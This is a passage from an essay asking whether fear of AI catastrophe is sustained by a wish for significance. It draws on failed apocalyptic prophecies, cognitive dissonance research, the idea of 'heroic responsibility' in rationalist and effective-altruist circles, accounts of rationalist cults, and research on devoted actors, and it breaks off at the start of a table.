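MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which cannot continue for long. After 10,000 years of even 2% growth, every atom in the galaxy would have to produce 10 billion billion times as much as the whole world does today. People are also likely to invent whatever decides the future during a period of rapid growth. He reasons that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a period, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years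 around us. But 10% divided evenly among 100 centuries is only 0.1% each, so growth alone gives little reason to think this century is the most influential.

AI could be a more specific reason to think the present is a turning point. Karnofsky argues that AI able to automate research would restart a feedback loop in which more resources produce more ideas, which in turn produce more resources. Many centuries of change might then happen in decades. When he wrote, he thought such AI was more likely than not to arrive by 2100. AI companies have since begun using their own systems for part of their research, so his argument is less speculative than it was. It still doesn't show whether anyone will be able to influence what happens.

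### Most influential or just unusually influential

Hardly anything Wendy might do depends on whether this century is the most influential of all. If AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone now alive, that is an emergency even if people in the year 9000 would face a more important decision, should humanity survive that long.

MacAskill has two replies. Some accounts of superintelligence imply that its invention will determine the whole future, so anyone who doubts that we live at the most influential time must doubt those accounts too. And if a later time will be more influential, we could save resources for it. The first reply counts against those accounts, but a catastrophe could happen even if they are false. The second is a reason to save some money, but savings won't help future people if a catastrophe prevents them from existing. MacAskill himself wrote in 2019 that even a 0.1%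 chance of living at the most influential time could justify putting significant resources into the work that would be best if we did.

The difference matters more for the purpose hypothesis. Someone who only needs a reason to act can settle for believing that their time is "unusually influential". If Wendy insists that nobody before or after her could matter as much, and gets upset when a friend suggests that people in 2400 might matter more, a wish for significance becomes a more plausible explanation.

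### What earlier mistakes can tell us

History shows how often people have felt they were living at a turning point. If Wendy's only evidence is that everything seems to be changing, her feeling should count for very little, because Li Si could have said the same. This history is less useful for assessing whether a particular technology could kill everyone, which depends on what the technology can do. Paul relied on revelation and Li Si on the weakness of rival kingdoms, and neither case helps us judge whether engineers can control a superintelligent AI.

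Claims about technology have a record of their own, however. MacAskill's post says that people overestimated the dangers of trains, bicycles and genetically modified crops, among other things. He calls these examples anecdotes and would like somebody to count how often people overreact and how often they underreact. Asbestos and leaded petrol would belong in the second group. And no record can include a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would have survived to write it down. (Groups that predict the end for a particular date are a separate case, because the date passes and everyone can see what happened.)

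People who exaggerate the importance of their own time may do so because they know more about it than about other times, and not because they want to feel important. Karnofsky says the idea that this could be the most important century fills him with a mixture of urgency, confusion and hesitance, and that he somewhat wants to vomit. People don't usually describe a comforting belief this way, though his reaction doesn't rule out a wish to matter, since people can feel sick about a responsibility and still be proud to have it.

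An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could have some people spend several hours with diaries and news reports from another period, such as the 1640s, and films about it, while others studied an unrelated subject. Everyone would then rate the importance of that period and of their own. If people exaggerate the importance of the present because they know it better, the gap between the two ratings should be smaller among those who studied the 1640s. If they exaggerate it because they want to matter, the gap should be about the same in both groups, since learning about the English Civil War would not give them a part in it.

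## What do apocalyptic groups do when their predictions fail?

Unlike Li Si's belief that he lived at the decisive moment of history, a prediction that the world will end on 21 December can be proved wrong on a particular day. Many people think believers then refuse to admit the mistake, believe more firmly than before and try to convert others, but this idea owes most of its fame to one small group near Chicago, and the best-known account of that group is unreliable. If that were the usual reaction, it would support the claim that purpose sustains beliefs about catastrophe, since evidence clearly would not be sustaining them.

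### The flood of 1954, as the psychologists told it

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois. Martin believed that beings from other planets guided her hand to write messages warning that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Laughead lost his job shortly before the predicted date for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively.

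The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. On 20 December they waited for a saucer with the others, who had practised a password and removed all the metal from their clothes. No saucer came. Early the next morning Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the psychologists, people who had been turning reporters away now eagerly contacted the press, and the most committed believers kept their faith.

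Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts conflict. Laughead could not get his job back by deciding that he had been wrong, so it was easier to accept an excuse for the saucers, and easier still if other people accepted it too. Festinger's team did not expect every failed prophecy to have this effect. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, list the five conditions they set:

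1. Members believe the prediction deeply.
2. They have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, undeniably.
5. Members have the support of other believers.

The new message also gave Martin's followers a much more heroic role. On the evening of the 20th they expected to be among the few passengers rescued, but by the next morning the message had credited them with saving the world. If a heroic role can sustain a belief after the evidence contradicts it, it should have done so here.

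### What the researchers' own notes show

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, checked the book against UFO magazines of the time and the researchers' notes, some from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. He concludes that Martin's followers recruited people before the predicted date and gave up the prophecy soon after it, which is nearly the reverse of the book's account.

Festinger's team wrote that Laughead sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954 and that apparently none of them printed it. But the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September, along with plans for a book of Martin's teachings, and printed a second letter in October. Since April, Martin had been writing down instructions from aliens to spread the news. One set of notes describes Laughead telling five teenage boys that the aliens would save only 144,000 people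 and adding, "You see, that's pretty select, isn't it?" He evidently thought being among the chosen would appeal to them.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Riecken wrote that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing" on 18 December, but the saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so Festinger's team could call the proselytizing a reaction to failure. They could not say the same of the instructions Martin was writing down in April, before that failure.

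The researchers also helped to produce the behaviour they reported. The group regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and Martin told him he was God's favourite son. When the saucers failed to appear, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken told him he had doubts and asked for help. Laughead said he had given up just about everything and "cut every bridge", and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing what became the message about the cancelled flood.

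Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, had introduced herself by recounting an invented dream in which a man rescued her from a flood. Martin took the dream as independent confirmation of the prophecy. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group.

In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a catastrophe. She later attracted new followers under the name Sister Thedra, and they compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. Kelly found that none of the volumes defends the flood prediction or the message that replaced it. He found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted, but they also stopped promoting the prophecy, even in magazines whose readers might have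 welcomed it.

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after 1954, and Gulyas doubts that flaws in the study do much to weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had already criticized scholars for judging Festinger's whole theory by whether recruiting rises. On UFOs, Kelly replies that Festinger's team didn't expect followers of a failed Christian prophet to give up Christianity, so by the same standard, continued belief in aliens does not show that belief in the flood survived.

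Kelly is right about the flood, but his word "recanted" is a little strong. Martin said she had never really expected a physical rescue, and Laughead suggested their spirits might have been lifted. These were excuses as much as confessions of a mistake. Kelly also says the researchers knew their main claims were false. Their notes show that they hid how much they had interfered and left out recruiting they knew about, but they may still have believed their own theory.

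The 1954 case therefore shows, at most, that a few people with unusually heavy commitments clung to an excuse for days or weeks, encouraged by a psychologist they revered. Citing it as proof that believers double down is a mistake. The heroic role did not preserve the belief either. Martin could have told her later followers that she had once saved the world, but she apparently never did.

### How other groups reacted

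In a study published in 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden followed a Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear war. About 135 people went into fallout shelters on 4 July and stayed for 42 days. A few hours after they came out, their leader asked whether they had been victorious, and they answered together that they had. They then reread the prophecies and decided that none had predicted an immediate attack. They concluded that God had been testing them and using them to warn a sleeping world, but they did not try any harder to recruit.

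Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, presents this group as having survived its test, whereas Kelly cites the same study as a case where conviction did not endure. What people say in front of their leader on the day they leave a bunker is weak evidence of what they will believe a year later.

Balch and colleagues spent much longer following a small Baha'i splinter sect led by Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Montana. Jensen announced that a nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980 and kill a third of humanity within an hour. His followers built shelters, wrote books and handed out thousands of leaflets, so they met all five of Festinger's conditions. When nothing happened, Jensen told them to teach as they never had before and brought a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took one. Recruiting stopped, and attendance at meetings fell sharply.

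Even so, nobody left for six months, and those who eventually did usually blamed doctrinal disputes or quarrels with other members. Jensen predicted another disaster in 1986, this time involving Halley's comet, and in the 1990s his deputy, Neal Chase, predicted 18 smaller disasters, most of them involving a nuclear bomb in New York. Members increasingly prepared explanations before the predicted date in case nothing happened. They said God might be testing them again, or Jensen might have miscalculated because he was only a man. By the mid-1990s hardly anyone prepared for the disasters, and one former official said people would be shocked if a prediction came true.

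Jensen and Chase behaved much more as Festinger would have expected. After each failure they sent out press releases, some as far as the Vatican, and after many failed predictions Chase boasted of "a 100 percent track record". This difference fits the idea that purpose sustains belief, because the two men had by far the biggest roles, and Jensen thought he was a figure promised in the Bible. But they also had reputations to protect, and Balch and colleagues did not measure what either man privately believed. Martin also had a leading role, but she gave up her prediction.

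Jehovah's Witnesses have predicted the end several times and still recruit door to door. Kelly cites studies by Joseph Zygmunt in 1970 and Richard Singelenberg in 1989, who both found that the Witnesses' recruiting suffered after a failed prediction. Singelenberg studied Dutch Witnesses who had expected the end in 1975.

The Millerites are the best example of a group whose belief survived a failed prediction. William Miller, an American student of the Bible, predicted that Christ would return in 1843, then revised the date twice, ending with 22 October 1844. He had perhaps 50,000 followers. When the last date passed, Miller confessed his error, but many followers thought they had been partly right. One of them, Hiram Edson, decided that the date was correct but marked a different event. He believed that Christ had entered the innermost room of the temple in heaven that day and had work to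 finish there before coming to earth. Those who agreed became the Seventh-day Adventists.

Festinger's team wrote that Miller's movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845, but Melton points out that several million Millerites were alive when he was writing. Some followers set new dates, such as 1854, but each failure left fewer people willing to accept the next date.

### Whether groups usually survive

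Melton concluded from cases like these that a failed prophecy tends to strengthen a religious group. He argued that outsiders notice only the prediction, while members also share a worldview, rituals and friendships, and rarely admit that the prophecy failed. In a 1999 review, Lorne Dawson was more cautious in his claims about recruiting but agreed that many groups survive.

In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2023) argues that a failed prophecy most often ends the group, and that scholars missed this because of survivorship bias. Suppose twenty groups expect the world to end on various dates, and seventeen break up within a month of being wrong. A sociologist who looks for apocalyptic groups ten years later will find the other three and may conclude that failed prophecies do groups little harm.

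Kelly also found that earlier reviewers had misclassified some of their cases. Of five groups Melton used as examples of survival, two broke up immediately, one lost many of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source said it no longer existed. Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's group as a survivor.

These corrections are enough to reject the claim that groups usually survive, but they do not show that failed prophecies caused the others to break up. Small new groups often break up anyway. The historian Greg Eghigian, whom Kelly cites, found that some local flying-saucer clubs of the period lasted only a few months. Martin's followers also scattered while the police were threatening to visit, a court was examining Laughead's sanity and Martin feared that the authorities would put her in a mental hospital.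 A fair test would compare groups whose predicted dates had passed with groups of the same age and size that had never predicted a date.

### What remains of cognitive dissonance

Psychologists have since tested Festinger's theory in many experiments, so it does not depend on the case of Martin's group. In the most common kind, researchers get people to write an argument for a position they oppose, then see whether their opinions move towards it. According to the theory, their opinions should move mainly when they feel they chose to write the argument, because otherwise they can tell themselves they had no choice.

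In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the original experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. The original had only ten people in each group and found a very large effect. In the new version, most laboratories asked students to argue for higher tuition fees at their own university. Researchers reminded some students that they were free to refuse and told others to begin. A third group wrote about a neutral topic.

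Students who had a choice felt freer to refuse, but having the choice made no difference to their opinions (-0.03 standard deviations). Those who had a choice and argued for higher fees ended up slightly more favourable to them than students who wrote about a neutral topic, by 0.26 standard deviations. This means about 60% of them were more favourable than the average student in the neutral group.

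Dissonance could explain that shift, because the students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted. But the most uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to higher fees than the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort. The students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments.

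A commentary, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that only students who felt free had brought their opinions into line with what they wrote. This partly supports the theory, but the students were not randomly assigned to feel free, and those who disliked higher fees least may have felt the least pressure. Replying in *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) point out that much of the earlier research on dissonance used samples too small to be reliable.

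So people probably do feel uncomfortable when they act against their opinions, and their opinions may shift a little afterwards. That is very different from a doctor believing more firmly in flying saucers after none came. The students had argued against their own view for a few minutes, whereas Laughead had watched a belief he had organised his life around fail in public, so we could not learn how he would react from any replication of the student experiment.

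### What helps a belief survive

In almost every case, believers **reinterpreted** the failed prophecy, saying that it had come true invisibly, that God had granted a delay, or that they had misread a date. They did so even when, as in Martin's case, it did not help for long. Reinterpretation is therefore a normal first reaction and a poor sign that the belief will last. Edson's reinterpretation may have lasted because it kept Miller's calculation, which Miller's followers had checked against their Bibles, and moved the event to a place where nobody could look. Kelly also finds that groups do better after a failure if they base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if they rely on one person's revelations.

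**Vague dates** help for the obvious reason that nobody can refute them. Joanna Southcott, an English prophet, told her followers in 1814 that she would give birth to a holy child at the age of 64. She died without having one. A follower named George Turner explained that the child had gone straight to heaven, which kept many people in the movement, but then he predicted that the child would return in 1820. That failure ruined him. Leadership passed to John Wroe, who said that the child would come back after a testing period of unknown length, and Melton found groups descended from Wroe's followers still waiting in 1985. The Millerites who stopped setting dates also lasted. These are survivors' stories, with the bias Kelly describes, but the contrast between Turner and Wroe comes from within a single movement. (AI forecasters who miss a date can also move it or make it vaguer, though many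 of them give probabilities.)

The evidence that **sunk costs**, the things people have already given up for a belief, keep them believing is weaker than Laughead's speech suggests. Sacrifices do make failure painful. The Journalist's Resource describes the non-event of 21 May 2011 as devastating for followers of the Californian ministry Family Radio, many of whom had sold their possessions. But Laughead lost his job and still stopped promoting the prophecy, and Jensen's followers stopped recruiting just when they had sacrificed most. The members who had lived through the failures of the 1980s were later the least likely to take a new date seriously. Perhaps people who have lost a lot through a mistake try not to repeat it, even if they are slow to admit it.

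**Social ties** appear to keep people in a group without necessarily preserving the belief that brought them there. After the disappointment of 1844, Edson and his friends went from house to house to encourage other believers. In Montana, friendships and shared work helped hold the sect together while interest in the predictions faded. But people can reinterpret a failed prediction without such ties. Members of the Universal Link, a network that expected a cosmic revelation by Christmas 1967, were scattered across Europe and the United States, and some still decided that the revelation had happened invisibly.

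The sect in Montana also shows that people can keep a sense of purpose after they lose interest in the prediction that gave it to them. As the dates came to matter less to its members, they started a choir, a television show and a council to prepare for world government, and the council's meetings grew longer and more frequent. Wendy might likewise keep her friends and her sense of purpose after she stopped expecting AI to kill everyone, if her charity let her work on ordinary problems with AI. If it didn't, she would have much more to lose by admitting that she had been wrong.

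## Do rationalists and effective altruists learn to see themselves as saving the world?

Dorothy Martin gave her followers a heroic role when she wrote overnight that they had saved the world. Rationalists can find one in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015. In this retelling, the young wizard applies scientific reasoning to magic. The journalist Max Read describes the book as many people's way into the rationalist community. It sets out explicitly what a hero owes the world, so it is a good place to start looking for the self-image that critics describe.

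### What Harry asks of Hermione

In chapter 75, Hermione has been trying to protect other girls from bullies at school. She thinks her job is done once she has told Professor McGonagall, but Harry disagrees. He proposes "heroic responsibility", which means that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He accepts no excuses, including the school rules, someone else being in charge, or having tried one's best. LessWrong's *Heroic responsibility* defines it as a responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it onto others.

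Ordinary duties are more limited. If a nurse notices that a prescription is ten times too strong, she should tell the doctor, and if the doctor ignores her, most people will mainly blame the doctor. A nurse who took heroic responsibility would ring the pharmacist, then the head of the hospital, and keep going until the patient was safe. Patients are better off with a few nurses like her, but if she felt the same way about every patient in the country, she could never stop working.

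Some readers think Harry is talking about planning rather than blame. We usually ask who is responsible in order to decide whom to criticize, but knowing that a teacher is at fault doesn't help someone who wants the bullying to stop. On this reading, the speech is sensible advice about pursuing a goal. But Harry does say "fault", and an anxious reader may take him literally.

Nothing in the speech is about AI. It becomes a call to save the world only for someone who already thinks AI may kill everyone, because preventing extinction is then the job she must get done no matter what. Heroic responsibility could therefore have given Wendy a reason to move to Berkeley and to think less of Colin for selling insurance, but neither of them could have learned from it how likely a catastrophe is.

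### The limits Yudkowsky set

Yudkowsky had already argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that people should not do whatever a good cause seems to require. He thinks humans evolved to believe themselves morally better than whoever is in power, and then to abuse power once they have it, so they should not trust the feeling that everyone would benefit if they took charge. He calls the human brain "corrupted hardware" and recommends rules against murder and against cheating to gain power, which people should keep even when breaking them seems to be for the common good. He still thinks that consequences ultimately matter, but he expects people to bring about better ones if they don't trust themselves to make exceptions.

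Yudkowsky does not think a hero can ignore moral rules, even though Harry can ignore the school's. He returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence by treaty and enforce the ban, with military force if necessary. He rejects violence by individuals, mainly because he thinks it would not work. If one AI company closed, he argues, others would buy the chips it had wanted and carry on. He compares such violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would fail however desperate the parent was.

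This argument depends on a forecast of what violence would achieve, so it won't restrain someone whose forecast is different. The rule from 2008 is safer because it applies even to people who are sure their own case is the exception.

Yudkowsky has also tried to talk people out of seeing themselves as heroes. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), he says that when journalists ask how he copes with the end of the world, he sometimes replies that he remembers it is not about him. He recalls someone who had expected to create human-level AI and, after meeting him, began agonizing about having almost destroyed the world. This person had never been close to succeeding. The overconfidence did not bother Yudkowsky, but he rolled his eyes because they had "found a new way of being the story's subject".

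That is a good description of how somebody can reverse their opinion of AI and still see themselves as the central figure. It counts against the idea that Yudkowsky, the community's most influential writer, simply flatters his readers. It doesn't prove that he has no wish to matter, and in the same essay he calls himself the author of his own life and says he has been choosing what kind of character to be since he was about nine.

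### Dignity instead of victory

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, had a new strategy called "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. But Yudkowsky was seriously arguing that humanity was not going to work out how to make superintelligent AI safe, or even try very hard, so people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. A commenter later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the only jokes were the title and one of the answers.

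Dignity here means improving the odds of survival, measured on a logarithmic scale. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, because each roughly doubles the odds. Someone who is almost certain of doom can therefore earn as much dignity as someone who thinks survival is fairly likely.

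People who are sure of doom could therefore still find some comfort in a heroic role, if they can take pride in improving very poor odds even without winning.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should try to improve the log odds of survival, but objects that "die with dignity" sounds demotivating and depressing. "Play to your outs" comes from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. The two sides assume the same level of danger and disagree about which attitude will keep people working. In this case, at least, people openly chose how to think about their role without changing their estimate of the danger to suit it.

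### Whether heroes do more harm than good

Some rationalists wish Yudkowsky had never spread the idea of heroic responsibility. One critic on LessWrong argues that this idea, or a similar one that people came up with on their own, has contributed to the race between AI companies. Each company can justify forcing superintelligence on everyone else by saying that it is trying to save the world. The critic adds that if Altman believed OpenAI's board was interfering with his mission, he would have had a duty to fight the board when it tried to fire him.

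The critic also worries about what happens when a hero is wrong. Societies have boards, courts and separate branches of government partly because people are biased and often cannot tell. Someone who doesn't think that another person being in charge excuses them from acting has a reason to override these checks, and others who admire heroic responsibility are in a weak position to object. Because it is easier to destroy things than to improve them, a few heroes with bad values or bad judgement could outweigh many good ones.

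One defender replied that the heads of AI companies are mostly seeking power, which is different from taking responsibility, though this claim about their motives needs its own evidence. The defender argued that a responsible person turns down money and prestige that would not help and keeps working on a problem after others have given up, while a person who wants power moves to whichever problem is being rewarded. Another defender said that the critic had misunderstood Yudkowsky, whose heroes have to succeed without breaking moral rules or fooling themselves. Company founders also often fight their boards without any theory of heroism.

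The critic was not persuaded, because Yudkowsky once proposed building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe. The critic argued that if Yudkowsky, who wrote about heroic responsibility, could apply it badly, other people will too, and that nobody knows whether adding moral rules would prevent this.

The critic has not shown that the idea helped cause the race, which the prospect of enormous profits could explain on its own. But the worry about boards and other checks is reasonable, because Harry's speech explicitly dismisses rules and people in charge. Yudkowsky's defenders are right that he sets limits elsewhere, but those limits are of little use to someone who reads only the novel.

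*Against responsibility*, an essay by someone who knows many effective altruists, goes further and argues that moral rules would not fix the problem. People try to control what they are responsible for, so a person who feels responsible for everything will try to control everything. Such a person first gives up any claim to their own money and time, since others need them more. They then see no reason to respect other people's claims, and start treating those people as obstacles or tools. They plan to gain control first and do good with it afterwards. But people with very different aims also want control, so those who meant to do good spend their time fighting and never get to do it.

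The essay says that this attitude produces two types of effective altruist. Some try to gain power and feel entitled to mislead people while doing so. Others become paralysed by guilt because they cannot work out how every small act, even drinking a cup of coffee, affects the universe. They look for somebody to tell them what to do, and so become followers of the first type. These are one person's impressions, and by the essay's own account many effective altruists fit neither description, but they offer a plausible explanation of how a single idea could make some people grandiose and others miserable.

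### An argument about whether to ask for more heroes

Effective altruists had a similar argument after one of them told university group organizers that he wanted members to feel *more* heroic responsibility. He thought the movement had become timid and too interested in small improvements, partly in reaction to the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, one of the movement's largest donors, had defrauded his customers. He asked for more ambition and urgency, along with firm rules against violence and a habit of enjoying the work.

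A reader replied on the movement's forum that heroic responsibility had a bad record even without FTX. If 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, they solve all of it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01%, 99% of it is left. The reader thought that people who feel responsible for everything take on too much, cut corners, and neglect useful jobs such as management because those jobs don't look like they could save the world. They may also justify a long shot by saying that even a 1% chance would be worth it, when the real chance is closer to one in a million.

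The speaker answered that people do far more harm by taking too little responsibility than by taking too much, and that nobody notices because the harm consists of things left undone. He had never heard of anyone leaving a useful job because it would not solve everything. Neither of them had counted cases, so the exchange doesn't show which mistake is more common. But the speaker would not have needed to ask members to start thinking like Harry if the movement already taught all of them to, which suggests that effective altruism is less uniformly heroic than its critics imagine.

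### What Brennan found

The best evidence about what happens to people who do think this way comes from Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan interviewed ten people associated with troubled groups on the edges of the rationalist community, and others who remembered its early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of their child's best friend. These connections helped Brennan get frank answers from people who are often hostile to outsiders, but friends of the author are not a representative sample. The interviews also can't be used to estimate how common such groups are, because Brennan went looking for groups that had gone wrong.

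Brennan partly blames the *Sequences*, Yudkowsky's essays on how to think more rationally. In them, Yudkowsky implicitly promises that people who learn to think better can solve all their problems and join a small elite who will shape the future of humanity. Brennan says this promise is false, and that many of the people it attracts want an authority to perfect them and then give them a part in a grand plan. They are disappointed to find ordinary people muddling through.

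The belief that AI may soon kill everyone adds to the pressure. It can make nursing or writing novels seem pointless, but most people don't have the skills to do AI safety research. Some are rejected repeatedly or move from one small grant to another. Others join any group that claims to be helping, or spend hours discussing the psychological problems that they think are stopping them from preventing extinction.

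Leverage Research was one such group, although AI was not its main subject. Its researchers wanted a complete theory of human psychology and questioned one another in sessions that could last six hours. Some of them came to believe that harmful mental processes, which they called demons, could pass from one person to another. In an essay quoted by Read, former member Zoe Curzi wrote that employees "genuinely thought we were going to take over the US government". Leverage also gave many researchers housing, meals, friends and therapy, so they had a lot to lose if they began to doubt its importance.

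The Zizians were far more dangerous. They are a loose group around a blogger called Ziz, who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 hoping to work on AI safety. According to Read, by 2019 a senior figure at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, had told her that she would probably do the cause more harm than good. In November 2019 she and three others wore masks and blocked the entrance to one of the Center's reunions. Significance-quest theory would predict that someone rejected in this way would seek importance by more extreme means, but it is easy to find that pattern in a single life after the event.

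Ziz's ideas put believers in a very select group. Read quotes a summary by someone partly sympathetic to Ziz, which says that each half of the brain is a separate person and that only about one human in 400 has two good halves. Someone familiar with the group told Brennan that it offered its members "a story in which they matter", but that making every action meaningful also made them obsessed with whether they were bad people. This person thought the members had lost their sense of proportion, so that a gunfight with the police seemed no more extraordinary than an argument about the dishes.

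Brennan links the Zizians to six violent deaths. Two of the dead were associates of the group. One was shot by a landlord whom another associate had stabbed with a sword, and the other was killed in a gunfight with border agents in Vermont in January 2025, in which an agent also died. The landlord was stabbed to death the same month. The other two victims were the parents of one of Ziz's friends. By the end of that January, police had arrested a data scientist over the landlord's death, and prosecutors had opened a case against the survivor of the Vermont shooting. A verdict won't establish how much a sense of destiny contributed to the deaths. Brennan mainly blames an obscure theory of decision-making under which the Zizians had to escalate whenever someone threatened them, and very few people who fear AI have heard of that theory.

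Brennan found that groups did better when they had practical goals that could succeed or fail. At Leverage, a team developing a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, while teams that spent their days analysing one another did not. Work meant to save the world involves a lot of paperwork and small changes to code, and it is hard to keep feeling heroic while doing it. Brennan thinks most rationalists adjust to this, but some want to do something as dramatic as the danger.

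Mike Blume was one person who adjusted. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community, and he lived in Benton House, a shared home meant to attract talented young rationalists. On mornings when he was tired, he told himself that the "lightcone", meaning the whole future of the observable universe, depended on his getting up and learning to program. He learned to program, and his mood improved. He doubts that anyone can live like this forever, because "you burn out on it eventually". He now works as a programmer and gives money to charities for AI safety and global health.

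Blume had exaggerated his importance to the universe at least as much as the people at Leverage had, and it did him good. Brennan attributes this to Blume's friends, who turned his idealism into a useful skill. Another person in Brennan's article had a similar experience without any cosmic stakes. He had been stuck in a dead-end job for years when someone put him in charge of construction for a camp at the Burning Man festival. He was soon running a team of a dozen people for 16 hours a day, and found he was good at it.

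### Making heroes or attracting them

The community may attract people who already want to save the world, or it may teach them to want it. Brennan's account of newcomers looking for a part in a grand plan supports the first explanation. So does Read's view that the forum's description of its ideal member, someone eager to improve and willing to follow an argument to a strange conclusion, also fits a person who might join a cult. That description would also fit a good graduate student. After the talk on heroic responsibility, one effective altruist wrote that by the age of ten they already cared more about justice than their siblings did. They doubted that heroism could be taught and suggested recruiting people who were already heroic.

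But the speaker himself said he decided to take ethics much more seriously after reading *Strangers Drowning*, which profiles people who make extreme sacrifices for others. Blume's thoughts about the lightcone probably also came from other people, since few people conclude on their own that the future of the universe depends on their learning to program.

The two explanations are compatible, and both are probably true. Many young people want to do something important before they have heard of Yudkowsky. The community can then tell them what the important thing is, how large the stakes are, and which sacrifices its members admire, much like the role of the narrative and network in the 3N model. If so, critics overstate the community's influence when they say that rationalists invented the heroic self-image, but rationalists can't blame it entirely on unstable people who joined.

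LessWrong's archives could help show how much each explanation contributes. For years the forum had threads in which newcomers introduced themselves. Researchers could check whether newcomers said in their first post that they wanted to save the world, and compare this with what they wrote three years later. If most of the heroic language was there from the start, that would be evidence for attraction, while an increase over time would be evidence for teaching. Researchers would also need to find people who had stopped posting, since those who never felt like heroes may have been the first to leave. Many newcomers had read the essays or the novel before they introduced themselves, so even a first post could show some teaching.

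Nearly all of this testimony is about how people behaved once they thought the stakes were enormous, not why they thought so. Ziz wanted to work on AI safety before she had a following, and the members of Leverage seem to have got their sense of destiny mostly from a theory of psychology. The testimony is therefore much better evidence that purpose affects how hard people work, whom they obey and what they will do for a cause than that it convinces them AI is dangerous. Blume's case counts slightly against the idea that people need a heroic role to stay convinced, because he still gives money to AI safety though he no longer gets out of bed for the sake of the universe.

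## When does commitment to a cause become unconditional?

Mike Blume eventually stopped telling himself that the universe depended on him, but other people have gone weeks without food or gone to jail trying to stop companies from building superintelligent AI. An outsider might conclude from these sacrifices that nothing could change their minds.

The anthropologist Scott Atran studies people who are willing to die for a cause, whom he calls "devoted actors". In *The Devoted Actor*, Atran (2016) argues that they hold values they will not bargain over, feel that they and their group are one, and act without much regard to the likely risks and rewards. Atran (2025) describes the will to fight as a quest for significance, which is close to Kruglanski's theory. But Atran predicts more narrowly that people will sacrifice most when they both hold a sacred value and feel at one with a group.

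### How researchers measure devotion

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to consider trading for material gain. It need not be religious, since people can hold democracy or a homeland sacred. To identify sacred values, researchers ask people whether they would give up a value in return for money or other benefits, for themselves or their community. Anyone who would accept a large enough offer has only a strong preference.

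The feeling of oneness is called identity fusion, and William Swann and his colleagues set out a theory of it in 2012. Researchers usually measure it with pictures of a small circle for the participant and a larger one for the group, which overlap to different degrees. Only people who choose the picture of complete overlap count as fused. Wendy could be proud of her charity and fond of everyone in it and still choose a picture in which part of her circle lies outside the charity's.

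### Offering money for something sacred

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people respond when offered money to compromise on a sacred value. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed the compromises in the survey, but only some said that no benefit to their people could justify one. These "moral absolutists" made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

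Each participant read a hypothetical peace deal that would create two states. The researchers randomly assigned people to read the basic deal, the same deal with a material benefit, or the same deal with a symbolic concession from the other side. They ran two experiments with each population, and these are the terms from one of each pair:

| Participants | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
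|---|---|---|---|
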